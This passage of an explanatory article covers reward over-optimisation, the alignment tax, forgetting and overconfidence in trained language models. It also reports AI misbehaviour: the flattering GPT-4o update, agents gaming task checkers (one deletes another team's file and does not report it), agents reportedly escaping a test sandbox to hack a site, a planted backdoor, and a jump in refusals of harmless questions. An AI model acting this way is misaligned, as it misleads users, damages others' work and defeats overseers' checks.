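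Larger reward models had a steadily smaller b, so training could go further before quality fell. More comparisons also helped, and a scaling law from 2026 has since quantified the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxy did barely better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, but collecting four times as many improved it substantially. Surprisingly, the size of the language model made little difference to where the gold score peaked. A 6-billion-parameter model had less to gain from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

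One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 samples, a small proxy reward model picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and scores on individual prompts can rise and fall sharply.

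The pothole also shows that the gold model is an imperfect measure of answer quality. The experiment measures the errors that arise when a proxy is trained on gold labels, but not the gap between human labels and what people want. The proxy and the gold model may also share some faults. If both score the same kind of answer too highly, the measured curve will understate the problem.

### Why the KL penalty acted like early stopping

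Gao and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with several strengths of KL penalty. Under a strong penalty, the model moved away from the reference model and then settled at some distance from it. Its gold score was then about the same as that of a model trained without a penalty when it passed that distance. The penalty limited how far the model moved along the curve of gold score against distance, without changing the curve.

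The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL. The theory predicts this, because the ideal solution has the highest possible proxy reward for its distance from the reference model. But the extra proxy reward did not measurably improve the gold score, so the gap between the two scores widened. The team then switched the penalty off for all their other reinforcement learning experiments.

If this holds more widely, a KL penalty limits the damage from over-optimisation only when a developer already has some idea of where the peak is. PPO's limit on the size of each update seemed to lead to less over-optimisation than the KL penalty, though the team couldn't explain why.

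### Direct preference methods

DPO can over-optimise even though it has no separate reward model whose errors a language model could exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained open models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC. They ran each method at seven values of β and used GPT-4 to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones.

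For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL and then fell. Models with a loose KL limit peaked a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data, then got worse. The smallest model started to deteriorate almost immediately. IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected answers, deteriorated less than the other two methods, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with it showed little or no over-optimisation. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the data are stronger evidence for the rise and fall than for the exact formula.

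Answers get worse under DPO for a different reason than under reinforcement learning. DPO's loss depends only on the answers in the preference pairs, so it does not constrain the probability of any other answer. Suppose one labeller prefers answer A to B, another prefers B to A, and the reference model gives both equally often. The loss is lowest whenever A and B remain equally probable. A model that gives each half the time meets this condition, but so does a model that almost always gives C, an answer no labeller ever saw. Rafailov and colleagues also trained small recurrent networks on a single pair of sequences. Both sequences became less likely, and a substantial share of the networks' probability moved to sequences outside the data.

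The usual training statistics did not predict the decline. After controlling for model size, the researchers found little or no relation between a model's win rate and either its training loss or its accuracy at ranking preference pairs. Discouraging long answers changed the tradeoff between KL and win rate but did not remove the over-optimisation, so length was not the only feature that the models exploited.

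### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

The simplest way for a proxy to be wrong is random noise. Suppose the proxy reward equals true quality plus an independent error, and both have normal distributions. An answer that scores s points above average is then better than average by

s × variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of error)

points on average. If the two variances are equal, half of every point of proxy reward is real. If the error has three times the variance, a quarter is. Noise of this kind slows the gains, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues proved this for normally distributed errors and showed that it also holds approximately when the errors stay within a very narrow range. Since their gold scores did fall, they concluded that either the noise had some other distribution or something besides noise was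 at work.

The ideal solution shows what has to happen for quality to fall. Let t = 1/β, so that a larger t means stronger training. Differentiating the average true value with respect to t gives

rate of change of average true value = covariance of true value and proxy reward,

where the covariance is over the answers that the trained model gives at that strength. Quality improves as long as the higher-scoring answers among these tend to be the better ones, and it falls once they tend to be worse. Independent noise cannot cause a fall, because the covariance then equals the variance of true quality, which is never negative. So some poor answers must have high scores because of the proxy's errors.

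In the three-answer example, the ramble has both the lowest score and the lowest value, so the covariance between score and value is positive while the ramble is common. Once the ramble has almost disappeared, the model mostly chooses between the useful answer and the flattering one, and the proxy wrongly scores the flattering one higher. The covariance reaches zero near β = 0.4, where the true value peaks. The same reversal appeared among Stiennon's summaries, where scores and human preferences eventually became negatively correlated. A reward model can therefore do well on a test set of ordinary answers and still make answers worse under strong training, because strong training produces answers that are rare in the test set.

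Gao and colleagues thought most of the fall came from answers outside the range of the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better within that range, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even where extra length no longer helps. In other experiments, the team had seen optimised models write very long answers when a short one would have been better. A proxy can also reward a feature that accompanies quality without causing it. Informative answers tend to be long, so length predicts quality, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative.

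These errors don't require the model to do anything deliberate. Gao and colleagues took their categories from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 classification of Goodhart effects, which also includes a case where the system manipulates the measure. In 2022, Gao's team considered language models too weak to do this, and warned that the team's formulas might no longer hold once models could.

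### Retraining the reward model

If over-optimisation comes from answers the reward model has never seen, a natural remedy is to collect human judgements of those answers and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimated what this could gain. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each stage and the same a and b every time. Adding up the stages gives

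R = d · (a − b · log d + b · log k),

which is b · d · log k more than a single run achieves. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, a single run has lost all its gain by 55 nats. Four stages over the same total distance would give a gain of about 5.1, nearly four times the peak of the single run. That looks too good to be true, and the team expected the formula to fail when the stages became too short. They did not test it. Even on these assumptions, retraining doesn't help with the losses from simple noise, which are part of a.

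Retraining the reward model can also go wrong, because the language model helps produce the data used to retrain it. Standard methods treat the reward model as fixed while they update the language model, so they ignore how current answers affect later scores. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) prove that the full objective contains an extra term for this effect. The term discounts an answer that the reward model currently overrates, because an accurate judgement of it would lower future scores. Without the term, training can keep favouring overrated answers, and retraining the reward model on those answers can reinforce the errors that led it to overrate them. They call this alignment collapse.

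Gauthier and colleagues demonstrated the collapse in simulation. A policy searched a ten-dimensional space for a single peak of true value, guided by a small reward network. They retrained this network over 4,000 rounds on the policy's 50 most recent attempts. Under the standard method, the policy moved towards the peak and then drifted away. When they added the missing term, it reached the peak. Collapse was most likely when the reward network was too small to represent the true value, and a larger network substantially improved the standard method. How bad the loop becomes therefore depends partly on the reward model's quality, as the peak did in Gao's experiments.

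The evidence from language models is thinner. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for 500 rounds, each time picking the best of eight answers, and compared the results on 817 questions from TruthfulQA. The version with the corrective term won 440 comparisons against standard retraining, lost 256 and tied 121. But computing this correction requires the true preferences, which are unknown in practice. A practical version estimates the correction from how the reward model's scores changed in its latest update. It had a small advantage, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties. Both comparisons test the correction against standard retraining, so they don't show that standard retraining made the model worse than it had been.

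### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it put pleasing users ahead of giving honest or useful answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

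OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how memory was handled and incorporated fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

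OpenAI's tests of the update had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. Two days after the full release, it concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version the next day.

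The episode shows a proxy diverging from true quality in a product that millions of people used, but it doesn't show an over-optimisation curve, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no comparison of weaker and stronger training on the same reward. A change in the reward alone can produce this kind of result. In the three-answer example, with the KL coefficient β held at 0.5, raising the flattering answer's proxy reward from 1.5 to 2 cuts the useful answer's share from 52% to 35% and the average true value from 0.58 to 0.45.

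### Agents that cheat on tasks

Many current models act as agents that carry out tasks with software tools. When the reward comes from an automatic checker, an agent can sometimes pass the check without doing the job, which developers call reward hacking. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

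OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models in the test. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same test, gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

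Gray Swan defines cheating broadly. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the definition covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. A check that measured only free space would have passed the agent.

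Such behaviour is much closer to actively manipulating the measure than anything in Gao's experiments. InternetUA also reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. It adds that Anthropic's research, published in August, found that models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. If so, a faulty reward can do damage well beyond the tasks on which the model learned to exploit it.

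To tell from cheating rates whether a particular model had too much training, Gray Swan would need to compare versions of that model trained for different lengths of time. But some of the most capable models on the list cheated least, so frequent cheating isn't an unavoidable result of building a capable agent.

### Is the reward to blame, or the amount of training?

There is a good case that the problem in all of these examples is a bad target rather than too much alignment training. If the reward model in the three-answer example gave the flattering answer its true value of 0.2, stronger training would always help. The average true value would rise from 0.71 at β = 0.5 to more than 0.99 at β = 0.1. Real training shows the same tendency. Larger reward models and more comparisons moved the peak outwards in Gao's experiments, and the long *Olmo 3* run, which relied heavily on automatic checks,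 was still improving when it ended.

But the amount of training still matters when the reward is flawed. With the original faulty reward, weakening the training by raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the average true value of the answers from 0.23 to 0.58, without correcting any scores. That is more than double the average for the untrained model. The same reward can therefore be a useful guide up to some strength of training and a harmful one beyond it.

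The two faults also call for different remedies. Stopping earlier is easy and doesn't require anyone to know which answers the reward model overrates, but it forgoes the gains a better reward would bring. Correcting the reward allows stronger training, but someone first has to find the error, and OpenAI's usual tests did not detect it in the GPT-4o update. Whether to call training past the peak "too much alignment" is partly a dispute about words, since a model that learns to flatter becomes less aligned with what its users value.

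## Abilities lost in alignment training

Over-optimisation spoils the quality that developers want a reward to measure. Alignment training can also damage abilities that the reward doesn't measure at all, so that a model becomes a more polite assistant and a worse translator. This loss is the alignment tax, which *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines by subtraction:

alignment tax = benchmark score before alignment training − benchmark score after it

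Subtracting a model's score after alignment training from its score before gives a fair comparison of two training methods only if both make the model equally safe or helpful. Suppose method A lowers the score by 2 points and leaves a model that complies with 20% of harmful requests, while method B lowers it by 4 points and leaves one that complies with 1%. Method A seems to lose less ability, but it might lower the score by 6 points by the time it reached 1%. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) therefore measures lost ability at a fixed safety target. Most studies instead compare one finished model with its starting point.

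In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike uses the term more broadly for any extra cost of alignment, and distinguishes between lost performance, development costs and delays before release. Leike's rough guess was that developing InstructGPT cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. InstructGPT's share of the computing power was much smaller, but development also includes software, researchers and paid labellers. Aligning GPT-3 took about nine months, and by the time of the essay OpenAI could do the same work in three. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) still uses "safety tax" for both lost ability and the difficulty of implementing a method, though a method can be expensive to develop without making the model any less able.

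Leike also suggests expressing lost performance as extra computing. If an aligned model has to write two answers and keep the better one to match its old score, it uses twice the computing, which is a tax of 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, the three extra answers on those tasks make a tax of 30%. Leike gives 40%, which counts all four answers. This method puts losses on different tests into one unit, but it works only where extra attempts can make up for the loss and there is a way to pick out the best answer.

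### How new training overwrites old abilities

A neural network uses the same parameters for many abilities. Each training step computes the gradient, which measures how the error on the current examples would change if each parameter rose slightly, and then adjusts every parameter a little to reduce that error. The calculation ignores everything outside those examples. If a parameter contributes to both polite answers and French grammar, training on polite answers may make the model's French worse. Researchers call this problem catastrophic forgetting, and Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989.

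Write g for the gradient of the error on the new goal, h for the gradient of the error on an old ability, and η for the size of the step. One step changes the old error by approximately

−η · (g · h),

where g · h means multiplying the two gradients parameter by parameter and adding up the results. If g · h is negative, the two goals pull the parameters in opposite directions and the old ability gets worse. With η = 0.01 and g · h = −2, each step adds 0.02 to the old error. If g · h is zero, the old ability hardly changes, and if it is positive, the same step improves both. Forgetting is therefore common but not inevitable.

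One remedy is to remove the conflicting part of each step, which is the approach of *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*. Another is to keep training on old material at the same time. If the old gradient enters each step with weight γ, the old error changes by

−η · (g · h + γ · (h · h)).

Since h · h is never negative, a large enough γ prevents the loss. If g · h is −2 and h · h is 0.5, any γ above 4 is enough.

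### InstructGPT's losses and their remedy

OpenAI used this second remedy for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning lowered the model's scores on several public benchmarks, so they added gradients from GPT-3's pre-training text to each update, weighted by a γ of 27.8. The scores below are for 175-billion-parameter models with worked examples in the prompt. F1 here measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

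| Test | GPT-3 | Reinforcement learning alone | With pre-training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP, reading comprehension with arithmetic (F1) | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a likely continuation (accuracy) | 79.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% |

Some scores rose even without adding pre-training text. Accuracy on RTE, a test of judging whether a passage supports a conclusion, went from 61.4% to 71.1%. Adding the text roughly doubled the training time, because the team used eight pieces of it for every answer the model wrote in training. It had little effect on which outputs the contractors preferred.

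A stronger KL penalty never fully restored the scores, even when the team raised β to 100 times its usual value on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. This is probably because the penalty compares the two models only on customers' prompts, which seldom require the abilities these benchmarks test. Pre-training text covers a much wider range of what GPT-3 had learned.

Longer training also weakened some abilities. When the team trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long, with the pre-training text included, its scores on SQuADv2 and DROP fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) also found that models lost more ability as the reward rose, and that averaging the parameters from before and after training gave the best compromise between reward and retained abilities.

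### Did larger models lose less?

A month after the InstructGPT paper, Anthropic published a more encouraging result. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested models of several sizes on seven benchmarks. They had not mixed any pre-training text into the alignment training. Small models lost ability on a wide variety of tests. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before alignment training when the prompt contained no worked examples (a negative tax), and about as well as before when it did. The exception was TriviaQA, a test of factual recall.

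The gain appeared only without worked examples, so the training probably helped the models recognize what a question required, which worked examples also do. The result is weaker evidence that the training made the models reason better.

InstructGPT's scores show no such advantage for size. With reinforcement learning alone, the largest model lost the most on both SQuADv2 and translation. The F1 score on SQuADv2 fell by 10.8 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 10.0 at 6 billion and 17.8 at 175 billion, while translation scores fell by 9.7, 5.5 and 13.4 BLEU points. The two projects used different data and methods, and most of Anthropic's tests asked for a choice between options or a single word, whereas translation and SQuADv2 require the model to write an answer. Size alone evidently does not prevent losses.

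### Counting forgotten answers

An average score can hide forgetting, because a model that scores 80% both before and after training may have forgotten a tenth of the answers and learned as many new ones. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares answers question by question, and counts a question as forgotten if the model answered it correctly before training and wrongly afterwards.

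Most of their tests were multiple-choice, so some of these changes were only lucky guesses that later failed. Suppose a question has k options, and the model's accuracy is a before training and b after it. If the model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know, it gets a share (1 − a)/(k − 1) of all questions right by luck. The share that then turns wrong by chance is

(1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b),

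which Harmon and colleagues subtract from the total. With four options and 80% accuracy both times, the correction is about 1.3%, so 10% raw forgetting becomes 8.7%.

Harmon and colleagues measured forgetting in almost 30 combinations of model and training on 12 public benchmarks. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, mostly on questions about culture and factual knowledge, but also substantial gains in mathematics. Training base models to reason step by step produced similar forgetting and larger gains. Larger models generally forgot less. Most earlier research on forgetting found much larger losses, and Harmon and colleagues attribute the difference to experimental set-ups that didn't match how developers actually train models.

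Even the corrected figures may be too high, because the models' answers were partly random. A model that gets a question right on 70% of attempts will get it right the first time and wrong the second 21% of the time, even with no training in between. The correction accounts for blind guesses but not for questions the model knows well enough to get right only some of the time. Running the same model twice would show how much of the apparent forgetting comes from this randomness.

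### When base models beat aligned ones

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, January 2026) reports a much larger loss. It compared eight base models with their aligned versions on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each model had 20 attempts at each problem, and the problem counted as solved if at least one attempt was correct. The percentages below are for four of the eight pairs.

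| Model | Base, no examples | Aligned, no examples | Base, eight examples | Aligned, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.50 | 84.84 | 83.25 | 85.82 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.72 | 67.02 | 96.21 | 97.42 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.82 | 58.15 | 95.37 | 91.51 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.86 | 67.63 | 97.88 | 95.83 |

Without worked examples, the base model scored higher than the aligned model in seven of the eight pairs, by 32.7 percentage points for Llama3-70B and 31.2 for Kimi-K2. With eight examples, the aligned model scored higher in four pairs, but the aligned Llama3-70B and Kimi-K2 still scored slightly lower than their base models.

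The team sampled the base and aligned models differently. It started each of a base model's 20 attempts with a different token, so the attempts could follow different lines of reasoning. For the aligned models, it used a randomness setting of 0.05, close to none, so the 20 attempts were probably almost identical. This matters a great deal when one success is enough. A model that gets a problem right on 12% of independent attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 20, but only a 12% chance if all 20 attempts are identical.

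The answer formats also differed. Base models wrote freely, and a small language model extracted their answers. Aligned models had to put their reasoning and answers into a strict data format, and the team used software to repair malformed output.

Without examples, the aligned Qwen3-0.6B scored 17 points higher than the aligned Kimi-K2, which has about a trillion parameters. The smaller model is unlikely to be better at mathematics, so the test seems to have measured something else, perhaps how well each model handled the required format.

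The paper's other tests are inconclusive. On a harder set of mathematics problems, replacing the grading program cut the Qwen3-14B base model's lead from 10.8 points to 0.8. On medical calculations without worked examples, the base model scored higher in six of eight pairs. However, all eight scores listed for the Qwen3-8B base model are identical to those for the Qwen3-0.6B base model in another set-up, so one set is probably a copying error.

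Munjal and colleagues say they wanted to know whether aligned models still outperform base models that get a stronger sampling method, and they leave a comparison with identical sampling to future work. Their design suits that question. To measure an alignment tax, they would have to give the base and aligned versions the same sampling method and answer format, and report how often the first attempt is right.

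### Erased or only hidden?

A lower score can mean that training erased an ability or that the model no longer uses it in response to the same prompt. Worked examples help distinguish the two. With eight of them, the aligned Llama3-70B's score on GSM8K rose from 58% to 92%. Eight problems are too few to teach a model school mathematics, so it must have had the ability already.

With pre-training text mixed into its training, InstructGPT trailed GPT-3 on DROP by 12.3 points when the prompt had no worked examples, but by only 1.9 when it did, so most of the missing ability was still in the model. Without the pre-training text, InstructGPT trailed GPT-3 on translation by 13 BLEU points even with 15 worked examples in the prompt. That ability may have been partly erased, or the examples may not have been enough to bring it out.

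Brief retraining is a stronger test, provided there is a control. Suppose an aligned model has become worse at translation. Researchers could train it and a similar model that never learned to translate on the same translations, then compare how many examples each needs to reach the aligned model's old score. If the aligned model needs 200 and the control needs 100,000, most of the ability had survived. If both need about as many, alignment training had erased it. The program-length measure of Vergara-Browne and colleagues could quantify the loss, since a shorter program for restoring the old score would mean the model had lost less.

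A model's scores can fall even when its parameters stay the same. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), researchers placed a prompt in front of programming problems to make the model behave like a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while those with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. The smaller models can't have lost the ability to program, since deleting the prompt would restore their scores.

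Sometimes a model seems to lose an ability because its answers have become shorter. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, trained a Qwen model on 519 examples of a plainer, more concise style. The median answer shrank from at least 1,329 characters to 152, and the model became about 22 percentage points less likely to include warnings that Korean rules recommend for investment advice, such as a warning that customers may lose their principal.

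Han then assigned the original and retrained models the same answer lengths. The gap shrank to between 3 and 5 points for answers of 400 characters or more, and disappeared for answers of 200 or fewer. The original model also left out the warnings when the assigned length was short. Further training on 1,076 examples, which took 26 minutes on a single processor, raised the rate of warnings by 60 to 82 points at every assigned length. Han acknowledges that the experiment's records are not enough to prove which version of the model produced which answers.

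Harmon and colleagues also caution that a model may still be able to give an answer it seems to have forgotten. They cite Kotha and colleagues, who argued that fine-tuning changes which task a model infers it has been given rather than erasing its abilities.

### Safety and reasoning

Many recent models are trained to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) credits Huang and colleagues with identifying a tradeoff between safety training and reasoning ability in 2025. Developers now often call the loss of reasoning ability the "safety tax". Researchers are still working on the problem. *SAVeR²* (2026) proposes to avoid the loss by selecting safety prompts of moderate difficulty and using automatic checks to reward the model.

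*SAVeR²* measures the safety tax by comparing the model after safety training with the reasoning model just before it. If reasoning training adds 30 points to a mathematics score and safety training then removes 5, the safety tax is 5 points, even though the final model scores 25 points higher than the one developers started with.

Training a model to reason better can also weaken its alignment. Kini and colleagues compared aligned models with versions trained further in reasoning. Average accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, rose from 49.8% to 70.8%. But the share of adversarial prompts that the models resisted fell from 80% to 20%, and the share of correct verdicts on short ethical questions fell from 59% to 26%.

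The safety and ethics results come from different models, the first trained on a stronger model's reasoning and the second through supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples. Part of the fall in ethical accuracy came from refusals, which rose from 0.5% to 83% on these harmless questions.

These results suggest that the order of training is part of the problem. Safety training and reasoning training can each overwrite what the other taught, because each stage optimises for its own examples. Training on both at once should cause less damage, for the same reason that pre-training text helped InstructGPT. The small *Olmo 3* trial is consistent with this, since adding safety examples to a mix of reasoning problems raised the average score.

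### Can KL divergence predict forgetting?

If forgetting depends on how far training moves a model, KL divergence might predict it. To test this, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools. They trained some with supervised fine-tuning and others with reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, then tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. Among models that did equally well on the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning had forgotten much less.

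The best predictor of forgetting under both methods was the KL divergence between the old and new models, measured only on prompts from the new task. In an image-recognition network small enough to train many times, a curve based on KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in the language models. The best version of KL averages over the old model's answers. The version normally used as a penalty, which averages over the new model's answers, did almost as well in the small network, at 93%.

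How much the parameters changed predicted the damage poorly, accounting for 34% to 58% of the variation. This fits the gradient formula above, in which damage depends on the direction of a step as well as its size.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to where its training answers come from. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness tends to keep the ratio of A to B, ending at 75% and 25%, with a KL from the original model of log 2.5, or about 0.9 nats. Training on written examples that always give B would also reach perfect accuracy, but with a KL of log 10, or about 2.3 nats. When the team trained the small network on examples chosen to keep KL as low as possible, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement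 learning.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. The main reason was that the model learned from its own current answers. Supervised fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting when the team generated new answers from the model before each pass through the data. The KL penalty wasn't the main cause, since removing it made little difference in most tests.

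One of their results complicates the KL explanation. Supervised fine-tuning on the original model's own correct answers still caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning. In theory, those answers are the ideal low-KL training set, because they keep A and B in their original proportions. Perhaps the model overfits when it trains repeatedly on a fixed sample of them. Chen and colleagues also found that a lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model did worse on the new task.

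Other evidence on KL is mixed. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the relationship between KL and forgetting in two models, with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters. More KL came with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less on another. Each comparison used only six training runs, which is too few to overturn the original finding but enough to question whether it holds generally.

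It is also unclear how far the advantage of reinforcement learning extends to training on human preferences. Both sets of experiments rewarded answers that a program could mark as correct, whereas InstructGPT used a learned reward model. With reinforcement learning alone, InstructGPT scored 51.95 on SQuADv2, while a separate version trained only by supervised fine-tuning scored 65.90. A learned reward also favours some acceptable answers over others, so training on it can keep moving a model away from its starting point after the answers are already good.

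### What is known about model size

Bai's and Harmon's results suggest that larger models lose less ability in alignment training, while InstructGPT's suggest that they lose more on some tests. None of the three studies held safety constant across model sizes. Canale reviewed the research on scale and found no earlier paper that directly measured how the burden of reaching a fixed safety target changes as models grow.

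In October 2026, Canale reported a pilot study of this question, with a plan of analysis registered in advance. It models the burden as

burden = a · N^α,

where N is the size of the model and a and α are constants for each kind of risk. If α is below 1, the burden grows more slowly than the model. The pilot used Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, a 144-fold range, and measured how much training computation it took to correct each problem.

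For false answers, α was −0.05, so the required computation fell by about a fifth over the whole range. For risky attitudes that the models expressed about themselves, α was 0.48, so the computation rose 11-fold. For sycophancy, the estimated α was 0.89, an increase of about 83-fold, but this result counted as undetermined under the pilot's rules. Canale also planted a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when it reads a certain trigger. Training on 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor when the trigger was known, but general safety training failed to remove it at four of the five sizes.

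The pilot measured the effort of training, not the ability that models lost, so it provides no direct evidence about the alignment tax. It used one training method for each risk and tests with only two possible answers. The first two results also held for Qwen3 models, but only up to 14 billion parameters.

Extrapolating to larger models is risky even for effort. Suppose a burden of 100 units consists of 99 units that grow as N^0.5 and 1 unit that grows as N^1.2. Over the first hundredfold increase in size, the total appears to grow with an exponent of 0.55. Over the next hundredfold, the exponent appears to be 0.88, because the faster-growing part comes to make up most of the total. In the pilot, the exponents for false answers and risky attitudes also rose towards 1 among the larger models. Canale makes no claim about today's most capable systems.

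## Overconfident and uniform answers

Many benchmarks check only whether a model's most probable answer is right, so they miss much of what alignment training changes. Suppose a base model gives the four options of a question probabilities of 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, and the aligned model gives them 94%, 2%, 2% and 2%. Both models get the same mark because the same option is the most probable in each. But in 16 sampled answers, that option will appear about six times from the base model and about 15 times from the aligned one.

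If the favourite is right on only 40% of such questions, the aligned model is overconfident, which is a calibration problem. If all four options were good answers, it has almost stopped giving three of them, which is diversity collapse. Either problem can occur without the other. A model that always answers "4" to "What is 2 + 2?" has no variety but is perfectly calibrated. Calibration doesn't apply to bedtime stories, since there is no correct one, but a model can still lack diversity by telling nearly the same story every time.

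### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

ECE = Σ (group's share of all answers) × |group's accuracy − group's average confidence|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them, its average confidence is 90% but its accuracy is 75% (45 right), a gap of 0.15. On the other 40, its average confidence is 50% and its accuracy is also 50% (20 right), so there is no gap. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

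A model can have a low ECE and still often be wrong. If it is right 40% of the time and gives every answer 40% confidence, its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't help users tell which answers to trust.

### Confidence before and after alignment training

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compared base and aligned versions of open models from Google, Alibaba and Meta. The results below are for MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in 14 subjects with up to ten options per question.

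| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, aligned | ECE, base | ECE, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4% | 39.8% | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.7% | 37.7% | 0.06 | 0.19 |

Calibration got worse in all of the models because their confidence jumped, while accuracy rose in some and fell in others, by five points at most. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence went from about 40% to over 90%, while Gemma-3-12B's accuracy fell from 34.7% to 33.6%.

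Hu and colleagues suggest that this loss is inherent in current alignment training methods, but its size varies greatly between models. Llama's calibration error on MMLU-Pro roughly tripled, while Gemma-3-12B's rose more than twentyfold. The tests measure only the model's internal probabilities, so they don't show whether an overconfident model would express doubt in words.

If training has only sharpened the probabilities, a simple fix is temperature scaling, which divides all the log-probabilities by the same constant. In the example at the start of this section, dividing by about 5.6 turns 94%, 2%, 2% and 2% back into 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%. Hu and colleagues object that this can't improve accuracy, because the options stay in the same order, and that finding the right constant requires labelled questions for each task. A single constant also works badly if training inflated confidence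 more on some questions than on others.

### Blending the base and aligned models

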